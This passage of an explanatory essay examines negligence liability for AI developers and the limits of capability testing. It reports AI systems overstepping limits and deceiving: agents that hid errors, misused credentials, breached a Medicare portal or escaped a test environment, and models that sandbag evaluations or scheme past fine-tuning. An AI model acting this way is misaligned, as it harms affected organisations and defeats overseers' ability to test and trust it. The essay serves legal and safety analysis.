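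The direct version of the argument needs human participants. Researchers have the model try to manipulate people in realistic conditions and compare its success with that of human persuaders. They must first get around the model's training not to manipulate people, by using an early version without that training, retraining the model or jailbreaking it. Otherwise, a low success rate could reflect that training rather than a lack of ability.

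Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that a sufficient result might be, for example, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. To reach that, the developer needs about 4,600 independent attempts per task without one success, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.01. If the model succeeded once, the developer would have to run more. At half an hour each, 4,600 attempts would take some 2,300 hours of conversation for a single task, whereas a software test of that size might finish overnight.

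Relying on volunteers also makes the results harder to apply to real employees. People differ in how easily they give way, so an average over volunteers may poorly predict the behavior of the one employee who is lonely, in debt or angry with the company. Volunteers also know they are in a study, and researchers cannot ethically blackmail them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in human uplift trials for cyberattacks, where volunteers may not have a criminal's motivation.

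A developer can argue indirectly that a model is incapable of manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing for three abilities that manipulation seems to require: knowing one's own situation, planning over many steps, and working out what other people think and want. Ordinary benchmarks can measure these without human participants. They consider the indirect argument weaker than a direct one, however, because it also assumes that manipulation always requires all three abilities. A model that plans badly but reads people well might still manipulate somebody in a short conversation.

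Manipulation tests are also vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Sandbagging is a form of deception, which is part of what the tests are meant to measure, so the models most likely to fake a low score are the ones with the ability in question. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that then-current models could sandbag. A year later Dassanayake and colleagues cited developers' own reports of models that had done so, and described existing countermeasures, such as adding noise to the model to see whether its score goes up, as incomplete.

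### How doubt accumulates

An argument can be much less convincing than each of its steps. A developer's case might need five claims to be true: the developer picked the right risk models, the proxy tasks track the real activity, the danger level is correct, the elicitation was good enough, and the margin covers later improvements. If the developer is 95% confident in each claim and the claims are independent, its confidence in all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

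The result does not depend heavily on whether the five steps are independent. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than 25%, so confidence in the whole is at least 75%. It could be as high as 95% if the steps could only fail together.

Confidence of 77% is enough if the argument only has to be more likely right than wrong, but not if it has to be nearly certain. Adding steps of the same quality would not bring confidence below 50% until the fourteenth step. For 99% confidence in the whole argument, the developer would need about 99.8% confidence in each of the five steps, and for 99.9% it would need about 99.98%. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about what criminals will try or how quickly prompting methods will improve.

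The 77% is the chance that the argument holds. The chance that the model lacks the capability is higher, because a model may lack it even if the developer's reasons for thinking so are faulty. If, to invent another number, there were a 90% chance that the model lacked the capability when the argument failed, the overall chance that it lacked the capability would be about 98%.

The 77% figure also wouldn't settle a negligence case in the developer's favor, because the jury would be judging the developer's care and not the model's ability. If the harm in question is a worm that could do millions of dollars of damage, a nearly one in four chance that the safety argument is wrong may itself call for precautions.

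In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of calculation on a small part of the cyber template, the claim that a developer could detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. They broke the claim into seven components. They found that a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in the whole claim, and doubted that anyone could reach that level. When they multiplied lower, made-up confidence levels, such as 60% that monitoring would notice every novel attack within a day, they got about 20% for the whole claim.

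Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely the template's defeaters were to be true, by asking fifty copies of a small OpenAI model to play experts and revise their answers over several rounds. Seven of the eight defeaters received estimates between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a model might scheme its way past fine-tuning, received 19%. These estimates are weak evidence, because copies of one model may share the same mistake. They also expected developers to deal with most of the defeaters before relying on the template.

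In a survey that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence in a safety case, and only one had a positive view. One reason for caution is that the numbers are multiplied together, so a developer that states a doubtful assumption gets a lower overall figure than one that leaves it out, even though leaving it out makes the model no safer. The numbers are more useful for finding the weakest step than for deciding whether to release a model.

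Developers can also gain confidence by adding a separate argument for the same conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises developers to judge thresholds on several kinds of evidence together. If proxy tasks give 77% confidence and an independent trial with human volunteers also gives 77%, the chance that both arguments are wrong is about 5%. This works only if the arguments would fail for different reasons, which would not be the case if the model deliberately underperformed in both tests.

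### Routes to harm that the tests miss

Critics of proxy tasks object that a model may fail all of them and still help cause the harm by a route the testers never considered, such as a worm that gets into the first machine with a stolen password rather than through a software flaw.

Goemans and colleagues consider identifying every relevant risk model to be perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind, and they do not claim to have solved it. They assume, without evidence, that some of their lists are complete, including the list of ways elicitation can fail. Testing the easiest risk models helps only if the developer has ranked them correctly. The template ranks them largely by the skill a human attacker would need, which may not match how difficult they are for an AI model.

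The same gap has appeared in practice. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, since that would take both stealth and awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines this argument. Reviewers in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) were surprised when an argument of this form did not prove that every route to harm needs both.

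Feakins and colleagues object that these safety cases treat a system as safe because the developer "cannot find issues" with it at release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that testing is only one step in showing this. They would want a developer to consider dangerous abilities before training and, for example, change the training methods to limit what a model learns about weapons.

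This criticism is fair, but harder to act on for AI models than for engines. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers build an aircraft to a specification, while developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Some developers instead argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one already in use. But a developer that kept detailed material on worms out of its training data would have a reason to expect the model to be weak in that area, and that reason would not depend on what its testers thought to try.

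Outside reviewers can find some of the routes to harm that a developer misses. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who is expected to take a side and needs an opponent. They cite a missile defence system that outside reviewers found could launch by accident. Clymer and colleagues would have regulators pay independent experts to write a "risk case" against the model, and would keep checking after release whether the original argument still held. Feakins and colleagues note that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, though as a replacement for safety cases rather than an addition to them.

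People who hold that a reasonable showing is possible accept that none of this guarantees that somebody will think of every route. They think the developer has to search at least as well as the people likely to misuse the model. If the worm's author used a method that hackers had discussed openly for months, the company's red team should have tried it. If the method surprised independent experts too, the company is in much the same position as the employer in *Doughty*.

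## The view that the harm is foreseeable whatever the tests found

Several legal scholars would deny that the worm company could be in the position of the employer in *Doughty*, who had no reason to suspect a danger. Everybody in the AI industry knows that criminals misuse models, that models malfunction, and that models sometimes pursue aims nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. The scholars argue that a reasonable developer should have anticipated any harm in one of these categories, even if attempts to produce that harm with a particular model had failed.

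### Unpredictability as the developer's choice

Abungu makes the fullest case for this view, using examples of AI agents that cause injuries by themselves. A hospital's scheduling agent places a heart patient too low on the surgery list, and the patient dies. An agent that runs household devices turns on a stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. In both cases the developer will say that nobody could have predicted the agent's mistake.

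Many scholars see this as a serious problem for negligence law. Yavar Bathaee asked how a "reasonable person" could foresee what a system's own builders could not. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argued that if nobody can forecast all the ways an AI system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests or precautions would be enough. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, reports that AI developers often make a similar claim on their own behalf, saying they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision.

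Abungu replies that the developers chose this unpredictability. Abungu borrows an idea from Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar: when engineers decide what to leave out of a design, they also decide where their responsibility ends. An engineer designing a coffee machine, for example, defines it by what goes in (water and beans) and what comes out (coffee), and leaves out where the water comes from. The developer of a neural network aims for accuracy and lets the training process find whatever rules achieve it, so nobody can read those rules afterwards. The developer could have accepted less accuracy and used a decision tree, a series of simple questions that a person can follow. With reinforcement learning, the developer sets a reward and lets the model learn how to earn it, giving up control over what the model does in each situation. Abungu thinks a developer who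 gained commercially from these methods should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

Abungu considers three objections. The first is that systems this complex are unavoidably opaque. Abungu answers that the complexity comes partly from design choices. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Abungu sees this as a late attempt to repair a problem the companies created by putting performance first. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way. Abungu responds that courts have sometimes found an entire industry's custom careless.

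The first of these answers works better for narrow models than for general-purpose ones. A bank that uses a neural network to score loan applications could have used a decision tree. But nobody knows how to make a decision tree that can answer a customer's email, fix a program and summarise a contract, so the worm company's realistic alternative was to build no general-purpose model. Abungu nearly concedes this by describing the choices as the reason the technology works as it does.

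A weaker form of the argument survives. A developer that releases a model whose behavior it cannot predict knows that the model will sometimes surprise people, so it cannot complain that a surprise occurred. But this does not show that the developer should have expected any particular surprise.

### Foreseeable harm by category

Abungu wants courts to apply this reasoning at the duty stage, where a judge can end the case before a jury hears it. Courts in Oregon and similar states already presume foreseeability at this stage, and Abungu proposes no change there. In Iowa and Nebraska, courts presume a duty but may set it aside for policy reasons. Abungu would let them do so only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security.

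The main change would be in states such as New York, where courts examine the facts closely before they recognise a duty. Abungu proposes that these courts treat a whole category of harm as foreseeable, namely any personal injury, to anyone, that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent the defendant developed.

In the hospital case, the developer could now argue in such a court that no reasonable developer would have anticipated the error, because it came from an odd interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. If the judge agreed, the patient's family would lose without a jury considering how the developer had tested the agent. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether the injury fell within the category, so the family would not have to trace the scheduling error to a particular design choice or show that anyone could have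 predicted it.

The test records would still matter later in the case, when the jury considers breach and proximate cause. Abungu would leave the rules on both as they are, because juries already look at the facts and the rules do not seem to favour either side. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had designed, tested and released the agent with reasonable care, and that this injury was not a foreseeable result of its conduct. It would lose only the chance to win early by arguing that nobody could have predicted the error.

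Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have criticised removing foreseeability from duty more generally. They think it unreasonable to require people to prevent injuries they cannot foresee, and doubt that such a requirement would make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that the courts that removed foreseeability from duty still consider it at later stages, and that injured people would gain access to a remedy even if developers took no extra care. Abungu also suggests that developers might respond with general precautions, such as more transparent designs.

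The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the worm's victims, who lost money and data. If the worm had shut down a hospital's ventilators, an injured patient might benefit, provided the model counted as an autonomous agent. Under Abungu's definition, an autonomous agent must be able to manage multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. Abungu defends the limit to personal injury by arguing that tort law has long protected people's bodies more strongly than their finances.

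Two other scholars reach similar conclusions without relying on developers' design choices. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) argues that tort law needs targeted refinements for AI, not a fundamental overhaul. According to Abungu, Herbosch would allow liability if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Herbosch's *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) also argues that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume.

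Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to apply a broad test of foreseeability at the proximate cause stage. He accepts that misuse and complex alignment failures make it hard to say what courts will find foreseeable. According to Abungu, Weil would have judges ask whether the developer could reasonably have anticipated the general type of risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm. Under this test, the worm company would gain little by showing that the criminal used a surprising method to get the worm from its model. If courts adopted both Abungu's rule for duty and Weil's for proximate cause, a developer's test results would matter almost only at the breach stage.

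### Past incidents as notice

It is easier to show that a developer should have anticipated a type of harm if something similar has already happened. Lawyers call this notice, meaning evidence that a defendant knew or should have known about a danger. Ramakrishnan discusses *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan would treat developers of AI agents in a broadly similar way. He thinks that fraud by an AI agent is readily foreseeable because models have already behaved deceptively in tests.

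OpenAI has published evidence of this kind about its own agents. In September 2026 it disclosed six incidents, the first reported under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). During training and evaluation, unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). In early October the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it would disclose more cases, though none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). On October 16 OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two incidents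 "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. By then it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

Some incidents affected other organisations. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Ramakrishnan cites another case, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, documented that case in July.

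OpenAI would now struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have expected one of its agents to enter an outside system without permission. Other developers would struggle too, since they can read the same reports and many train their models in similar ways. But a company that released its model in 2025 could not have known at release about an incident in June 2026, though the incident may be a reason to add safeguards or withdraw the model. A company that took months to discover an incident can argue that it did not know, but the plaintiff can respond that a careful company would have noticed sooner.

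An incident also puts developers on notice only of reasonably similar harms. An agent's misuse of credentials shows that agents may exceed their authority, but it is little evidence of whether a model could help an amateur write a worm. The worm's victims would have better evidence in a February 2026 case, cited by Ramakrishnan, in which a hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data. They could also cite the promise that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 to red-team their models for misuse, including ways the models might make weapons easier to develop. A company can hardly claim that a type of misuse was unimaginable if it had promised to look for it.

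Many of OpenAI's disclosures came from its own training and evaluation. On the category view, tests that find no problem don't help a developer show that a harm was unforeseeable, but tests that do find one are further evidence against the developer. Ramakrishnan worries that this kind of legal exposure discourages companies from looking for problems.

### Liability without carelessness

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil would go further and make some AI developers pay for harm even when they had taken reasonable care. Weil compares them to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, who must pay for the injuries that result however careful they were. The law applies strict liability to these activities because they are "abnormally dangerous", meaning that they are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. Weil thinks that much the same is true of developing the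 most advanced AI. Ramakrishnan lists related proposals by Matthew Scherer, who would normally apply strict liability to AI that a regulator had not certified as safe, and Renee Henson, who would apply it to catastrophic harms.

Foreseeability would still have a small role. According to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even with reasonable care, and is not in common use. Weil considers frontier AI development uncommon because it takes so much computing power. Developers could use test results to argue about how dangerous that development is. But once a court had decided that it was abnormally dangerous, the worm company could not escape liability by showing that it had tested its model carefully.

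In a manuscript of July 2026, Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with some of the most worrying cases, because a court looks for a precaution that the defendant should have taken, and there may be none against "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model may itself have been careless. He cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes Lord Reid in the English case of *Bolton v Stone* (1951), who said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would be inviting punitive damages if it defended its release of a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the danger.

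Ramakrishnan's main objection to general strict liability is that it would make developers pay for misuse of their models' ordinary, useful abilities. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. He also imagines a model that makes it easy to send emails in bulk, which a criminal uses to spread malicious software. Few people would think either developer should pay just because its model had helped.

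Such a rule would also discourage developers from offering services that mostly benefit other people. Suppose a developer's model can answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse too often, because the developer bears the full cost of the harm and receives only a small part of the benefit. Weil and others would correct this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidised developer would save money by refusing that question, so a subsidy would have to reward specific answers in specific circumstances, which no government is likely to manage.

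Strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan objects less to this version but doubts that courts could draw the line. If running a whole cyberattack counts as abnormally dangerous, courts would have to decide whether finding flaws in sophisticated code also counts, and then whether finding flaws in simple code does. American courts have also generally refused to impose this kind of liability on sellers of dangerous items, such as guns, as opposed to users.

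His last major objection concerns harms so large that they would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The chance of this is 2% with no safety programme, and the developer can choose among three programmes. Since it cannot lose more than it has, its expected loss under strict liability is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion:

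| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The basic programme is cheapest for the developer, but the comprehensive programme is far better for society. It costs $190 million more and reduces the expected harm from $2 billion to $200 million. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If juries accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because $50 million is less than $60 million.

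But negligence does not solve the whole problem. If juries required the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability. Even then, it would save money by choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan accepts that neither rule gives developers enough reason to prevent harms on this scale, and calls for regulation before release.

### When a model behaves like a wrongdoer

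Ramakrishnan does agree with supporters of strict liability that some plaintiffs should not have to find direct evidence of carelessness. His examples are a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic man's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, after which the man kills her. Plaintiffs in such cases could probably find evidence in the company's files, but the expense of finding it would reduce the value of any settlement and might stop some of them from suing.

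Under the negligence doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer carelessness from a type of accident that ordinarily happens because somebody was careless. Product liability has a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" for AI models. A plaintiff who proved that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the question of breach to a jury without an expert witness or any other evidence of carelessness. The jury could still decide for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had taken care. In both versions, the plaintiff would have to prove injury and causation.

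Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud or assault, if a human did it. They could also ask whether the model violated society's clear expectations of safety or the developer's specific intentions for it. Ramakrishnan thinks they might leave "malfunction" undefined at first, as they did with "defect" in early product cases.

Ramakrishnan would also change the rules on duty, because a plaintiff who could get to a jury on breach would still lose if the developer owed them no duty. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer generally has no negligence claim, since there is usually no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them. This duty would cover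 financial losses that Abungu's proposal leaves out.

The malfunction doctrine would make it easier for people to sue without hiring an expert, which matters because few experts are free of ties to the industry. Many independent testers used to work for AI companies and may still own shares in them. Their organisations also rely on those companies for access to models.

Ramakrishnan justifies the doctrine by arguing that an egregious malfunction is strong evidence of negligence. Either the developer neglected a precaution that would have revealed the problem, or it knew about the problem and released the model anyway. This argument is less convincing when the behaviour is very rare. If a model encourages self-harm in one of every ten million conversations with distressed users, a careful developer that ran 100,000 realistic test conversations would almost certainly miss it, but 300 million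 real conversations would produce about 30 cases. The doctrine allows the jury to infer carelessness but doesn't require it to, so the developer could use these figures in its defence.

Whether the worm's victims could use the doctrine might depend on what the criminal asked for. If he openly asked for a worm to attack a company and the model wrote it, a human programmer in the model's place would probably be an accomplice. If he split the job into dozens of innocent-looking requests, a human who answered them would have done nothing wrong, and the victims would probably have to prove carelessness in the usual way.

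### The developers' answer

Developers can object that foreseeability no longer limits liability if it includes every harm in a known category. Misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover almost every way an AI agent could injure somebody. Treating all of these harms as foreseeable would bring back much of the *Polemis* rule, which made careless people liable for unforeseeable harm. American courts have held that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have valid licences, even though dealers can foresee that some customers will drive dangerously.

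The problem is worse for general-purpose models. The developer of a model that reads X-rays can make a reasonable list of what might go wrong, but a general-purpose model can contribute to an enormous range of human wrongdoing, and risks that nobody can list are hard to insure against. Ramakrishnan notes that courts had a similar concern when they refused to hold makers of non-defective components liable for defects in other companies' finished products. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, goes further. He has argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models, a position Ramakrishnan calls indefensible. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, whose argument Weil summarises in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), fears that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. He also thinks it premature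 to rely on tort law while the norms of AI are still forming.

These are good arguments against general strict liability but weaker ones against Abungu's proposal. That proposal covers only personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, and it lets careful developers defend themselves at the breach stage. Even so, a developer that cannot get a case dismissed early must hand over documents, pay experts and risk a jury trial, so it may settle a claim it would have won.

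Ramakrishnan is concerned enough about this to suggest that judges should perhaps dismiss many misuse claims early, sometimes by ruling that there was no duty. Abungu wants judges to do nearly the opposite. They differ partly because they have different cases in mind. Abungu's main examples are agents that injure people through their own errors, while Ramakrishnan is worried about users who use helpful answers to do harm. A court could recognise a broad duty for an agent's own actions and a narrower one for what users do with its help. But Abungu's category expressly includes misuse, so the two proposals conflict if a criminal uses an agent to injure somebody.

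Developers have their strongest argument at the breach stage, where it matters how likely the harm was. Knowing that people misuse AI models helps little in estimating the chance that this model would help someone write a worm. If the worm company's model could not exploit a flaw in even a simple practice program after serious elicitation, the company had less reason to spend money on filters against worms than a company whose model could. It should still have considered the possibility of a worm, but how worried it should have been depends on how much its tests were likely to have missed.

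## How far testing falls short of what a model can do

Researchers can estimate how much a test missed by retesting the model with more effort and comparing the two scores. The difference is only the part of the elicitation gap they closed, since someone else may later get more out of the model.

### Early surprises

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, which made an OpenAI model write out its working before it answered. The model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set. Anyone who had taken the original scores as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of about four.

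A year later, Davidson and colleagues compared ways of improving a model after its main training. For each one, they estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Some gave the same improvement as using 10 to 100 times more training computation, according to a summary by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who study what drives progress in AI.

Google's *Project Naptime* (2024) is closer to the worm case. Meta researchers had published tests of whether models could exploit software flaws and found that models did poorly. Google's researchers gave models a debugger, a way to run code and several attempts at each of these tests. The best score rose from 5% to 100% on one group of tests and from 24% to 76% on a more advanced group.

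In these three cases nobody knew beforehand how much ability the models had. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* by training models to perform badly unless the request contained a password. Prompting without the password often failed to restore the hidden skill, but a little further training on good solutions usually did. This somewhat supports Clymer and colleagues' view that developers should fine-tune a model before concluding that it lacks an ability. It is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody hid on purpose.

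The first tests in the Kojima and Naptime cases were very basic, and the models had neither tools nor room to reason before answering. Developers now routinely provide both, so their test results already include most of those gains. More recent studies show how much results can still improve when the first test was reasonably good.

### More computation

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured what models gain from longer runs (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models.

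Testers normally stop a model after a certain number of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues raised that limit to between 5 million and 30 million tokens per run. When a model ran short of working memory, it summarised its earlier work and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and in the rest they gave it no useful feedback. They counted a run as a success if any answer was correct, except on the medical benchmark, where they took the best partial score.

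The benchmarks had very different usual limits, so the raw gains are hard to compare. The last column below shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the limit.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
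| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The researchers raised the limit on TerminalBench by only a little over a third, which may explain why the gain looks negligible. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, however, raising the limit about 600-fold made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems, so solving one more would add over eight points.

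The cybersecurity results matter most to the worm company. The institute had already run ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit. It had also given five models a simulated 32-step attack on a network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at that limit. The oldest had stalled, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

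A developer that stops a cyber test at a few million tokens may report a score below what the model could reach with more. It can check by plotting the score against the number of tokens. If the score is still rising when the test stops, more tokens would probably raise it further.

Newer models tend to make better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early as the budget grew, while later models' scores generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that testing with a fixed budget can understate the ability of each new generation by more than the last. A developer that measured a small gap in last year's model cannot safely assume that the gap in this year's model is as small.

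Extra attempts also helped. Average scores rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam between a model's first answer and its best one. They rose by 14.2 points even on HealthBench, where longer runs barely helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, models given feedback on whether each answer was right doubled their initial score, while those without feedback improved it by about 40%.

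A criminal writing a worm can run the code, see that it fails and ask again, so he is in much the same position as a model with feedback. Somebody asking how to make a nerve agent cannot check the answer so easily, so a model that gives one right answer among twenty wrong ones is much less useful to them than its score suggests. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

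### Better tools

A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, manages its notes and decides when it acts again. People who use AI for programming often suspect that testers use poor scaffolds and so underrate models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has checked whether its own measurements have this problem.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It had measured the horizons of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 with its own simple scaffolds. METR (2026) repeated the measurements with Claude Code and Codex, which the two companies had tuned for their own models. Neither product did significantly better than METR's scaffolds. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat its scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Raising Opus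 4.5's token limit from 8 million to 32 million also barely changed its horizon.

One reason may be that people normally use these products interactively and correct the model as it works. In METR's tests the model worked alone, and GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering more help even though there was no user to reply.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* describes a similar comparison with two other models, three publicly available scaffolds and 50 tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by at most eight percentage points, but the number of tokens a model used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

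Gundlach and colleagues found larger effects in results for 18 models on a public leaderboard. After they allowed for price and benchmark difficulty, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did. In the strongest cases, a scaffold built for one kind of task matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. On a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, one scaffold improved some models' scores but lowered others'.

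These findings can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. METR compared its scaffolds with other competent general ones. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with one particular general scaffold, and they warn that the specialised ones may work only on the benchmark they were built for. If a test already uses a good scaffold, switching to another may not raise the success rate much, but it may make each success far cheaper.

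Cost matters because attackers can use only the methods they can afford. The amateur in Goemans and colleagues' example had $1,000. Suppose a model needs $50,000 of computation to write a working exploit. If somebody publishes a scaffold that cuts the price to $500, the amateur can afford it. The model's success rate with unlimited money has not changed, so a developer that tracks only success rates would not notice.

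None of these comparisons changed the models themselves, so they don't measure how much further training would have added. An attacker with a copy of a model, or access to a service for retraining it, could also try further training.

### Why the gap is becoming harder to measure

A benchmark becomes saturated when models solve so many of its tasks that it can no longer detect improvements, as the Frontier Model Forum notes for cybersecurity tests. A saturated benchmark cannot support an inability argument, which depends on tasks that the model fails.

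METR has had to replace its own tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people much longer. They report that the time horizons of leading models now double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

Long tasks take a lot of labor to calibrate because people have to do them to measure how long they take. If three people each attempt 50 tasks that take 27 hours each, they need 4,050 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work for one person, not counting the time to design the tasks and check the scoring. By its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

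The resulting measurements are imprecise. Even after METR added tasks, the upper end of its range for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If the estimates of how long people take were consistently off by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, leading models improve by that much in a little over four months.

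Equal multiples of task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that kept its model at a tenth of a dangerous task length would therefore have a much thinner margin if that length were 30 minutes than if it were 5 hours.

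Work that calls for judgement is harder still to score. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and had its own staff assess the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Choosing a good target for an attack and working out how to win an employee's trust are probably tasks of this kind.

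Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. The model may have seen the solutions to a cyber exercise during training. The exercise also specifies exactly what to look for, and simulated networks often have no defenders. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark performance with the work that AI companies give their models. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

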